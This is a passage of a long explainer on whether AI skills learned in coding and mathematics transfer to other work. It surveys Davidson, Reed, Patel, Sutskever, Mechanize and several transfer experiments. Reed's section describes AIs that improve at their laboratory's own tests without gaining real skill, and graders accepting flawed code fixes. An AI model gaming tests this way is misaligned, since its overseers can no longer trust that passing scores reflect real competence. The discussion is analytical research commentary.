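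He also proposes that AI companies develop a learning method on coding and mathematics, then test how quickly it learns the game *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software or a government's outdated computer systems. They can add a few real-world tasks, discard whatever fails to transfer, and try again. Evolution never tested human learning on anything like tax law, so companies that deliberately test for transfer should have an advantage. But these are mostly tests on computers, and a method could pass them and still do poorly where feedback is slow and people react to what the AI does.

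### Learning the rest of the economy

Even if the algorithm carries over, AI will still need experience of each job. Davidson imagines 1,000 people in an occupation recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, which would produce about 300 years of experience. But all of it would come from the same four months. The recordings might include hundreds of difficult customers but no recession, and they couldn't show how a decision turned out a year later. For skills specific to one position, Davidson expects the AI to shadow the person who holds it, like an apprentice, which would take longer.

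Davidson is more worried that companies will refuse to share their data, since it may be what protects them from competitors. An AI company could offer more than the data is worth to its owner, but he shows how even that can fail. Suppose three firms in the sandwich industry each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the firm that held out now owns something scarce and can take $4, leaving $1 for the other two to split. Each firm would therefore rather be the one that holds out.

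Davidson thinks exclusive deals are more promising. The AI company trains a model on one firm's data and lets only that firm use it. Learning is slower than if firms pooled their data, and employees or regulators may still object, but once one firm has automated its work, its competitors will find it hard to refuse similar deals. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Like his estimate for the explosion itself, this is a judgement, and it depends heavily on how many firms cooperate. Hospitals, schools and government departments face much less competitive pressure to do so.

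### Reed's case for real-world practice

The most direct reply to the plan is *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), which appeared four months before Davidson's report. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that automated AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. He thinks AIs become good at what they can practise, and AI companies have nothing suitable for them to practise on for most tasks. He warns readers that some of his claims are bombastic.

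The internet has plenty of writing about most jobs but few records of people doing them. It has many articles about negotiation, for example, but few actual negotiations. Code is an exception because the programs posted online are themselves the work. Reed compares training a language model on writing about a job to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He says Claude, Anthropic's model, can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. He argues that better sample efficiency doesn't solve this, because an algorithm that needs a thousand times less data still needs some. If the internet had never existed, he guesses, developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make the same progress in AI coding, and he thinks most jobs are in that position today.

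Simulated practice doesn't solve the problem either, in Reed's view, partly because AI researchers can't judge success at work they don't understand. Even in software, where grading is relatively easy, automatic graders make many mistakes. Reed cites evidence that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. An isolated laboratory that trained its AIs to run restaurants would need a test of that skill, and the AIs might keep improving at the test without getting better at running restaurants. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed calls the result a "Goodhart Singularity", where AI appears to approach superintelligence but has mostly learned to pass the laboratory's own tests.

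Reed also thinks that some of the necessary information doesn't exist yet. Whether people will pay for a new dish depends on their preferences and on how rival restaurants respond. Customers and rivals reveal this by acting, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy until the restaurant opened. The economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central planning. Reed also gives an example from the board game Twilight Imperium. He spends weeks working out a strategy for a twelve-hour game, and the other players make it useless within about five minutes.

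Finally, Reed considers whether the AIs could leave the data centre with little knowledge but an excellent algorithm for learning on the job. He doubts that they could develop one there, because comparing learning algorithms requires testing them on a varied set of real problems, as evolution did. He concludes that AI will acquire most skills outside coding through slow and expensive use in the real economy. AI companies could instead recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and recording the workers, but that would also take years.

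Reed also doubts the plan's first step. He told Transformer that AI research involves many skills that people learn only through experience, such as coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. He included chipmaking, though a software intelligence explosion wouldn't require it. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work for months, the first attempt to train on the recordings would fail. The plan depends most on automated researchers inventing new paradigms, and he expects them to be particularly bad at that.

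### Where the disagreement remains

Reed's point about missing records is strong against an AI that stays in the data centre, but weaker against Davidson's last phase, in which people record their work and companies let AI learn from it. New employees also learn how a firm operates without having seen any record of it beforehand. Once some data exists, a lot depends on whether the AI needs three months of it or three thousand years. But recordings may not be enough for jobs like negotiation, because they don't show what would have happened if the negotiator had asked for more. To find out, the AI would have to ask for more in negotiations with real counterparties, who can walk away.

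Human entrepreneurs don't know in advance what customers want either. They open a restaurant, see what sells and change the menu. An AI that learned as fast as they do could do the same, so Reed's argument applies more to what it could know on its first day than to how quickly it could improve afterwards. Many jobs also depend very little on discovering what a market wants. A payroll clerk, for example, needs to know the rules and the firm's records.

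Davidson assumes that AI companies have some real tasks to test on, experts they can pay and information from their customers. He told Transformer that if AI could quickly learn to practise law, play Pokémon and predict drug discoveries, it would probably have mastered a general way of learning. Pokémon is easy to test in a data centre, but law and drug discovery are harder because a lawsuit can last for years and a predicted drug still has to be tested in patients.

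Davidson and Reed draw opposite lessons from evolution. Davidson stresses how narrow the savannah was compared with everything people have since learned, while Reed stresses that it was a real environment full of varied problems. Nobody has yet built a learning algorithm with human sample efficiency on digital tasks, so nobody can test whether that efficiency would carry over to the physical and social world. Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that developers of these cars followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but needed decades because safety and practical limits slowed every round of learning. Davidson could reply that the cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice than a teenager does, and that the plan is to remove that difference.

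The dispute is mainly about speed. Davidson expects most work in competitive industries to follow the explosion within a year, while the sceptics Transformer summarises think the necessary advances might take five years, 20 years or longer. Reed still expects the world to look very different in 50 years, so AI could be transformative on his account too, but only after a long period of learning in public.

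### Better algorithms or better data

Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate from past "algorithmic progress", the rate at which the computing needed for a given level of capability falls. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the computing needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. But his estimate includes every improvement other than more computing, and some of these may have little to do with algorithms.

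*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argued that much of the improvement credited to algorithms came from better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributed the difference to a larger dataset that matches the skills people test. He admitted that he had no detailed evidence and suggested testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of computing.

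*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained models using published methods and public text datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest model size they tried, newer data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using both reduced it fifteenfold over the period, or about 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the product of the two factors. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers note that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare. They also note that many design changes were valuable because they made very large training runs possible.

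Another explanation is that a few algorithms became more valuable as models grew. In *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT compared a modern Transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network for text. Ho reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 computing operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, the gain would exceed 20,000-fold, mostly from the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and data. He cautions that this estimate extrapolates the results over five orders of magnitude.

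Both explanations weaken the case for the forecasts. If past gains came from human expertise improving the data, that source of progress weakens once AI surpasses the experts, and Davidson accepts that forecasts, including his own, may then be too aggressive. If past gains depended on larger training runs, they will be harder to repeat during an explosion, when hardware by definition grows slowly.

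Researchers often express the chance of an explosion through a number r, defined so that each doubling of cumulative research multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If AIs do all the research, and the amount they do per month rises in proportion to efficiency, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.5, that factor is about 0.7, so progress accelerates. Davidson says that if algorithmic progress would have been half as fast without growth in training compute, estimates of r should also be halved. Halving 1.5 to 0.75 raises the factor to about 1.2, so progress slows. He agrees that this could very plausibly block an explosion, though he counts it as a shortage of compute, not data. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a related objection, that researchers need ever more compute for their experiments.

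Some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it. Ho explains that many of them assume software improves only threefold a year. A higher rate would raise r, while the dependence on scale would lower it. On balance, he thinks an explosion is less likely than he used to, but he doesn't rule it out. Ho and Whitfill write that the data and assumptions behind the whole debate are weaker than most people realise, and they call for experiments.

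Even if past gains came mainly from better data, automated researchers might be good at producing it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher cited in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, notes that many past improvements to pretraining data are the kind they could find by trial and error, by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. Ho suggests that better RL environments alone might conceivably drive an explosion. However, the experiments on data and model design cover only pretraining, and many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. Developers have published too little about the computing they use for reinforcement learning to allow a reliable estimate of its rate of progress.

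## The view that broad transfer is required

In Davidson's plan, AIs that learn inefficiently do the research that produces an AI that learns as efficiently as a person. Others think AI must be able to apply what it learns to unfamiliar work before it can be transformative. They disagree about whether current methods will produce this ability. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks researchers still lack an essential idea, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued much the same until late 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, expect current methods to produce broad transfer once the training is varied enough.

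### Patel's dilemma

In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that the boom in RL environments was evidence against AGI arriving soon. By AGI he meant something like AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Companies were paying to train models on one program after another, but people don't have to practice every program they might use. He wrote that building in these skills beforehand is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

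Patel sees the same problem in robotics. After very little practice, a person can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely, so he considers the hardware good enough. Developers still go into a thousand homes to collect data on picking up dishes and folding laundry, which he blames on the learning algorithm. He also quotes Beren Millidge, who compared the new training industry with the era of expert systems, when companies paid experts to put their thinking into programs. Experts now supply worked examples instead, and Millidge took the effort this involves as a sign that models lack the core of learning.

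Patel recounts a dinner at which a biologist said AI would struggle with microscope slides. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel objects to the work involved. Somebody would have to train the model to recognise macrophages in slides as the biologist's laboratory prepares them, then do the same for the laboratory's next small task.

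Suppose it costs $20,000 to label the slides, train a model and check it, and the biologist spends 50 hours a year on the task at $60 an hour. The model would save $3,000 a year and take almost seven years to pay for itself, and the laboratory may well change its stain before then. If 1,000 laboratories prepared their slides identically, the cost would be $20 each. So Douglas's argument that instruction is cheap when many copies share it works for tax returns, but not for a duty that exists in one workplace. Patel thinks jobs are full of such duties and that they change from day to day. He concluded that no predefined set of skills could automate even one job.

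The calculation depends heavily on the $20,000 cost. If an AI could collect the examples, ask the biologist about the doubtful ones and run the training itself, the cost might fall to a few hundred dollars. Ryan Greenblatt suggested something similar for the podcasting chores that Patel described in an earlier essay, from June 2025. He thought fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would handle them, and that an AI could probably run the process, but nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use feature. This would still be task-specific training, but much cheaper. It would help less with duties that come up too rarely to supply examples.

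### Skill and the ability to learn

A week before Patel's December essay, Sutskever discussed a related puzzle in Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Models pass very hard tests but also make baffling mistakes. For example, a model fixes one bug but introduces a second, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second.

Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that companies choose training tasks partly to raise scores on the tests they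 will report when they release a model. If models also generalise poorly, that could explain much of the gap between their scores and their usefulness.

The comparison doesn't show that heavy practice makes a learner narrow, because the second student already had what Sutskever calls the "it" factor before starting the 100 hours. A model also isn't limited to one working life. Its developers could give it 10,000 hours of contests, 10,000 hours of maintaining old code and 10,000 hours of talking to customers. In the interview, Patel raised both this option and the alternative of finding a way to make practice in one environment improve performance in others.

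Sutskever considers that alternative fundamental. Like Davidson, he points out that people learn skills, such as mathematics and programming, that are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He infers that people have a better way of learning, and takes this as proof that a machine could have one too. He says he has ideas about how it works but won't discuss them publicly.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, had made the underlying distinction precise in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its weightings, his formula averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

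generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew at the start, experience is the practice it received, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from that practice. Sutskever's second student scores higher because less practice makes the denominator smaller. But a skill that took extensive practice can still have large effects. A model that needed a million practice returns to learn tax law would be unintelligent by Chollet's measure and could still put accountants out of work. His distinction between skill and intelligence matters most where a system can't be trained in advance, because the situation is new or the examples don't exist.

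Sutskever expected the present approach to "go some distance and then peter out", though it might still earn companies enormous revenue. In November 2025 he estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He pictures it as a superintelligent 15-year-old, eager but ignorant, who would learn to be a programmer or a doctor rather than start out knowing every job.

### What the dilemma leaves out

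Patel's dilemma leaves out the period before on-the-job learning arrives. A company that expects it in two years can still profit from a spreadsheet environment that pays for itself in six months. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says bluntly that the reason to buy environments is that more training data clearly works and learning on the fly doesn't. He also asks, supposing it did work, what would happen to the lessons when the model resets every two months.

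Targeted training could also produce automated researchers that find a better learning algorithm, as in Davidson's plan. Patel had heard this reply and found it "super implausible", since people have been looking for that algorithm for most of a century and the automated researchers would lack even a child's ability to learn. He added that nobody needs a consultant's PowerPoint skills to automate an AI researcher, so the companies' spending on such skills suggests they expect poor generalisation to continue. That inference is weak, because a company that expects to automate research still needs revenue to pay for its computers, and consultants may be good customers.

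On-the-job learning may also come in stages. In the forecast *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote, developers fine-tune their model every week and eventually every day, using more and more data from its real work, before they find a more elegant method. Kokotajlo described this in his reply to Patel's June essay, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He gave even odds of human-like on-the-job learning by the end of 2028, earlier than Patel's 2032, because he expected AI that codes better than people to speed up the research.

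Other readers thought Patel was blaming the models for problems caused by a lack of engineering. In the June essay, he had compared prompting to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then sending them away and writing notes for the next student, who has to play from the notes alone. Mowshowitz replied that the notes can run to hundreds of thousands of words, that the model can build its own tools, and that the teacher can rewind and try the same student again. When Patel complained that a model picks up his writing style during a session and then loses it, Mowshowitz suggested starting each session with a set of good examples. He also pointed out that employers put years into training people but very little into adapting an AI to one job.

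A reader of the December essay made a similar point about coding. Much of the value of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code comes from the software around the model, which took serious work to build. Anyone who judged the models by how they performed in a chat window would have underrated them. Similar software may still have to be built for other occupations.

Patel thinks this explanation excuses too much. He argues that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy almost at once, and that an AI with human abilities should find it even easier, since it could read a company's files in minutes. Employers would spend trillions of dollars a year on such workers, and AI companies earned far less than that. Patel raised this with Amodei in their February 2026 interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*. Amodei answered that large firms adopt even an easily installed product like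 Claude Code months after start-ups do, because lawyers, security staff and several layers of managers have to approve it, but he agreed that models had not reached AGI. Delays of months can't account for most of the gap between AI revenue and the world's wages.

The second half of the dilemma is also about AGI in particular, and AI could be transformative while falling well short of automating 95% of office jobs. Mowshowitz argues that people would reorganise work around what models can do, and Amodei thinks AI companies could earn trillions of dollars a year without solving on-the-job learning. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng describes current progress as piecemeal and laborious, much as Patel does. He doesn't expect AGI within a few years, but he does expect piecemeal improvements, together with the models' limited ability to generalise, to keep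 driving rapid progress.

### Mechanize's prediction

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and it often beat models that had been carefully fine-tuned for that task. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predicted that reinforcement learning would soon go through the same change. They agreed with the sceptics that the models of the time performed well in the few environments they were trained in and deteriorated quickly outside them. They proposed training on thousands of varied environments, which they estimated would total about 10,000 years of equivalent human work. They expected the resulting model to adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

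A few weeks earlier, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, had called poor generalisation "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". A model that practises in one environment can raise its score by learning that environment's quirks. With thousands of environments, each quirk helps with only a few tasks, while habits such as reading the instructions closely and checking one's work help with nearly all of them, so training should favour the general habits. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu thought that with enough variety, models would become able to learn from their own successes and failures in real use, the ability Patel found missing.

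Training on many environments might not produce broad transfer. A large network can store many separate tricks, so it could learn the quirks of thousands of environments and still perform poorly in a new one. Experiments on transfer are needed to find out how much variety would prevent this.

### Replication training

Barnett and colleagues needed far more practice tasks than anyone could write by hand, and they proposed getting them from existing software. They called the method replication training:

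1. A developer picks a program that already exists. Simple command-line tools that carry out obscure hashing or encryption algorithms are a good start.
2. The developer pairs the original program with a detailed specification of what it does.
3. The model writes its own version from the specification.
4. A grader compares how the two programs behave and rewards the model if they match exactly.

Hashing is a good starting task because errors are easy to detect. A hash function turns any input into a short code, and a small error usually produces a completely different one. Harder tasks can involve copying websites, professional software and games, some of which would take a person months. To succeed at those, a model has to follow long instructions exactly, notice its earlier mistakes and keep working rather than accept a result that only looks right.

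Barnett and colleagues concede that writing good tests takes a lot of engineering, and that programmers rarely have to copy a program exactly. Every task also comes with a full specification, so the model gets no practice at working out what a customer wants or whether the program is worth building. Barnett and colleagues doubt that replication training would automate all labour. A model that became an excellent programmer this way might still be poor at management, or at planning outside software. They describe the method as a possible step towards the next one, much as pretraining had to come before replication training.

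Mechanize sells RL environments, so it gains if AI developers believe that a shortage of environments is holding them back. Both essays also end by inviting engineers to apply for jobs at the company. The founders' doubts about full automation are more persuasive because they don't help the company sell environments.

### Amodei's comparison with GPT-2

Amodei gave a similar argument from experience when Patel asked him why companies build environments at all if models will soon learn like people. He recalled that OpenAI trained GPT-1 on perhaps a billion words of literary text, much of it fan fiction, and that getting better at that text did little to improve its performance on other kinds. Generalisation appeared with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the internet. He also recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, in effect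 performing a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem.

Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and now to many other tasks. He said Anthropic uses the environments for variety and isn't trying to cover every skill, just as nobody tried to show GPT-2 every possible sentence. He said models already generalise substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, though he gave no figures. Patel and Amodei explain the same purchases in opposite ways, since a company could buy a thousand office environments either because it expects no transfer or because it hopes to create it.

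One problem with the comparison to GPT-2 is that internet text was varied from the start, because billions of people had written it for their own reasons, whereas somebody has to build each environment and its grader. It is also unclear how much of GPT-2's success came from transfer. Patel suggested to Sutskever that pretraining may not generalise better than reinforcement learning, and may simply include so much data that most tasks resemble something in it. Lists of house prices, for example, are common on the internet. If the breadth of the data is the main explanation for GPT-2's success, developers would need environments on a similar scale to repeat it.

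Another difficulty is the cost of computing. Amodei said that scores on a wide variety of tasks rise with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. Such gains can be reliable but very expensive. Patel cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing, or six successive tenfold increases, to give a boost comparable to a new GPT generation.

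### Learning within a session

Amodei also questioned whether models need to change their weights on the job. He described in-context learning as a weaker, shorter-term version of what people do at work. A new programmer might take six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read it into its context and start working. Patel replied that programmers are unusual because so much of what they need to know is written in the code. His own video editors spend months learning his tastes and those of his audience. Amodei thought an AI could pick this up from past edits, online comments and conversations with the staff, and guessed that it would do the job as well as an experienced editor within one to three years.

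Six months of work might fit in a context window. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that people take in about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, six months of work, or roughly 1,000 hours, comes to two million words, compared with the million-token contexts Amodei was describing. But an editor also watches hours of video, which takes up much more space than words, and users report that models get worse as their contexts get very long. Amodei called this decline an engineering problem and suggested that it may come from training models on short contexts and then using them on long ones.

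Patel found that answer revealing. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from later in 2026, he asks how practice at office tasks could prepare a model to build a business if practice at short tasks doesn't even prepare it for long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, which was about the length of a model's input.

His stronger argument in that essay concerns what he calls "grindability". It is easy to check whether a model has completed a computer task such as placing an order, yet models had improved at using computers much more slowly than at coding. A thousand copies of a model can each practise on an identical copy of a program, but Amazon would block a thousand bots that kept trying the same checkout. Developers can build replicas of websites, and coding models may soon do this for them. Nobody can build a replica of an election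 or a court case and run it a thousand times with one decision changed. For work like that, as Reed also argued about restaurants, a model must either generalise from tasks it can repeat or learn from very little experience.

### Signs since the predictions

By the middle of 2026 developers were doing much of what Mechanize had recommended. Patel says their main bet is that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving. He grants that models could by then handle longer and more ambitious coding problems within a session. But a year after the prediction he still called it "an open empirical question" whether such training would generalise to everything else.

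The market for training data also suggested that reinforcement learning still relied on training for each separate task. Patel found job listings for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, for lawyers to write realistic securities filings and for consultants to write model market research. He estimated that each skill required at least hundreds of experts. GPT-3 had reduced the need for task-specific training, and a comparable change in reinforcement learning should eventually do the same. The listings don't rule out progress towards that change, because a company seeking varied training data would also hire all these people.

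Patel changed his forecast for a different reason, the speed of progress in mathematics. In November 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and would be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. AI had solved famous mathematical problems without showing much ability to ask new questions or found new fields, and he thinks AI research depends less on those abilities than mathematics does. A company mainly wants to know which training methods work, so it can gain a lot from a system that keeps trying and combining existing ideas.

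Patel therefore now accepts an idea he dismissed in December 2025, that AI could transform AI research without first acquiring basic learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still holds that current models lack these abilities and are less productive because of it, and he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work.

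Ege Erdil, one of the three Mechanize authors, is now more cautious than Patel. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam. That would be good evidence of transfer if its developers had not trained it on those games.

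## How far training on one kind of task carries over to others

Erdil's video games would test a model that doesn't exist yet, but researchers can already run smaller tests of the same kind. They train a copy of an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) on one kind of task, then compare the copy with the original on tasks that weren't in the training.

### From mathematics and code to law and medicine

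Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards helps in subjects the training doesn't cover. They used 16 benchmarks in three groups: mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes questions on medicine, law and finance.

The observational part of the study compared 18 open-weight models with the models their developers had started from. Fourteen of the 18 had been further trained on mathematics, code or both. On average, these 14 scored 11.08 percentage points higher than their starting models on mathematics and 5.82 points higher on code, but 0.27 points lower on knowledge-intensive questions. Models further trained only on mathematics also gained 4.77 points on code, and those further trained only on code gained 15.44 points on mathematics.

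The individual results behind these averages vary widely. One coding model with 7 billion weights gained 30 points on code and lost 23 on everything else, while a version twice as large gained about 25 points on code and 24 on the rest. The developers also used different data, algorithms and settings, any of which might explain the results.

Hu and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they trained the models themselves. They made three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights and trained each on 40,000 problems from a single domain, with the same algorithm and settings. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and code but got worse at knowledge-intensive questions. The copy trained on code also got worse at those questions. None of the three improved significantly on its untrained domains taken together. The mathematics result was similar with a different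 training algorithm. When they started from a Llama model with 3 billion weights, performance on the untrained domains did improve, but only by 1.41 points, compared with 6.47 on mathematics.

One study's explanation is that gains carry over between tasks that share a pattern of reasoning. Mathematics and code both proceed by fixed logical steps in an exact notation, so a habit of checking each line helps with both. Legal and financial questions often require interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence, but how to do this differs between the two subjects. On this account, practice in one subject shouldn't help much with the other, and a finance model in the study did get worse at legal and medical questions.

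The third copy, which was trained on knowledge-intensive questions, fits this pattern less well. It improved significantly at mathematics but got significantly worse on the knowledge-intensive benchmarks. Hu and colleagues suggest that less structured reasoning includes structured reasoning. But because the training didn't improve performance on knowledge-intensive questions, this result is a poor test of whether skill at them carries over to other tasks.

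Some of the pattern may have a simpler cause. A question about a drug interaction depends on a fact that practice at algebra doesn't supply. A few of the benchmarks may also have measured the form of the answers more than their content. The finance model's score on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, fell from 3.26% to 1.28%, and both scores are far below the third or so that guessing would get. The study is good evidence that training on mathematics does little to improve a model's legal work, but much weaker evidence about why.

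### Separating the prompts from the reward

Training on ordinary conversation seems to carry over to other tasks more than training on mathematics does. Comparisons between the two usually change both the training prompts and how the model is rewarded, so Yin, Fu and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, varied these separately in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, and used 5,000 prompts and the same algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web (mostly in science and engineering) or chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which checks only the final answer, or from a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences that scores the whole response.

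| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

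All five runs ended up about equally good at mathematics and code, but they differed greatly at conversation. A verifier gives a clear solution and a muddled one the same reward if both end in the right number, so training with it doesn't reward clarity. A reward model can score the two differently, but correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in quality. Replacing the verifier with the reward model therefore added only 4.4 points to the conversation score with mathematics prompts, compared with 12.7 points with web questions. Answers to chat requests vary most in quality. More checkable data didn't make up for the lack of a reward for quality. General-Reasoner, which other researchers trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3% on conversation.

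Training on chat helped with mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, which is harder to explain because only 4.4% of the chat requests were about mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues tentatively suggest that a good reward model has learned something about correct reasoning.

The starting model probably also matters, because almost any practice at answering may bring out what a model has already absorbed in pretraining. In one test, training on 1,000 chat requests raised the code score to 83.5%, and training on 5,000 raised it no further. When the team repeated four of the runs on a Llama model that already followed instructions, the gains were much smaller. Its mathematics score started at 43.6% and ended between 42.6% and 47.8%. The small model that Hu and colleagues trained had also already learned to reason from a larger model's examples. The two studies are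 consistent if early practice improves a model across many tasks and later practice mostly improves the skill being practiced.

The improvement comes at least partly from better reasoning. Yin and colleagues found that reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while formatting errors were rare throughout. They didn't do this analysis for code.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Tencent, had less success with open-ended practice. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, they report that training on open-ended requests alone rarely led a model to work through a problem step by step or reconsider its approach. Reward models tend to score longer answers higher, so the model wrote longer answers without thinking more beforehand. They therefore mixed about 36,000 chat prompts with more than 300,000 from mathematics and science,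 and penalised answers that grew much longer than the reasoning behind them. Yin and colleagues tested fairly short answers, without a separate thinking stage. Chat practice may be enough for problems of that size but not for ones that need long deliberation. Even in their study, the model trained on mathematics scored slightly higher on the hardest competition problems, at 14.3% against 11.7%.

The Riverside experiments also found some interference. Further training on mathematics lowered the chat-trained model's conversation score from 61.2% to 52.2%. Mixing the two kinds of prompt from the start, and scoring both with the reward model, gave a conversation score of 54.0% with little loss at mathematics. Such losses would be a problem for the coverage view, but the model was small, and interference is more likely in small models.

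### From office work to software

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested transfer in longer tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion weights, on 363 office tasks. A task might involve a browser, a spreadsheet and a calendar, and a successful attempt typically took 30–40 rounds of tool use. None of the tasks involved software engineering.

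The trained model nevertheless improved at software work. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can resolve problems in real code repositories, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult command-line tasks, its score rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. Its scores on three benchmarks of general tool use rose by 3.5 to 9.6 points.

Mehta and colleagues compared records of the two versions at work and concluded that the training had changed how the model worked. In one office task, the original model produced a partial catalogue of 44 books, read its own file back and declared the catalogue complete. The trained model compared two views of the source data before it continued. It was similarly careful with software. When it moved code from one place to another, it searched for parts of the program that still referred to the old location, while the original only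 confirmed that the new functions were available. The share of SWE-Bench Pro attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. Checking one's work is useful in almost any job, which may be why it carried over. (Undesirable habits can spread from narrow training too.)

The study is limited as evidence for transfer because Mehta and colleagues trained the model only once at this scale and did not test for statistical significance. A rough calculation suggests that the SWE-Bench Pro gain isn't just chance variation across tasks. The benchmark has 731 tasks, so if we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, and the gain is 2.6 times that. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has only 89 tasks, so its gain of 2.8 points amounts to two or three tasks, which could easily be chance. Neither calculation accounts for variation between training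 runs.

The source of the gain is also uncertain. The original model almost never completed the office tasks, so before reinforcement learning the researchers had it imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, a stronger model from Moonshot AI. Those attempts contain office work, but they also show how a more capable system plans and checks its work. The original model may therefore have picked up habits that Kimi had learned elsewhere, possibly from software tasks. The researchers say they didn't design the experiment to separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning.

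The training tasks were also somewhat similar to the tests. Some involved command-line work, and low-scoring attempts earned some reward for using tools and finishing normally. The authors work for Surge AI, which sells this kind of training data and benefits if customers believe that training on it transfers.

### From coding to other coding

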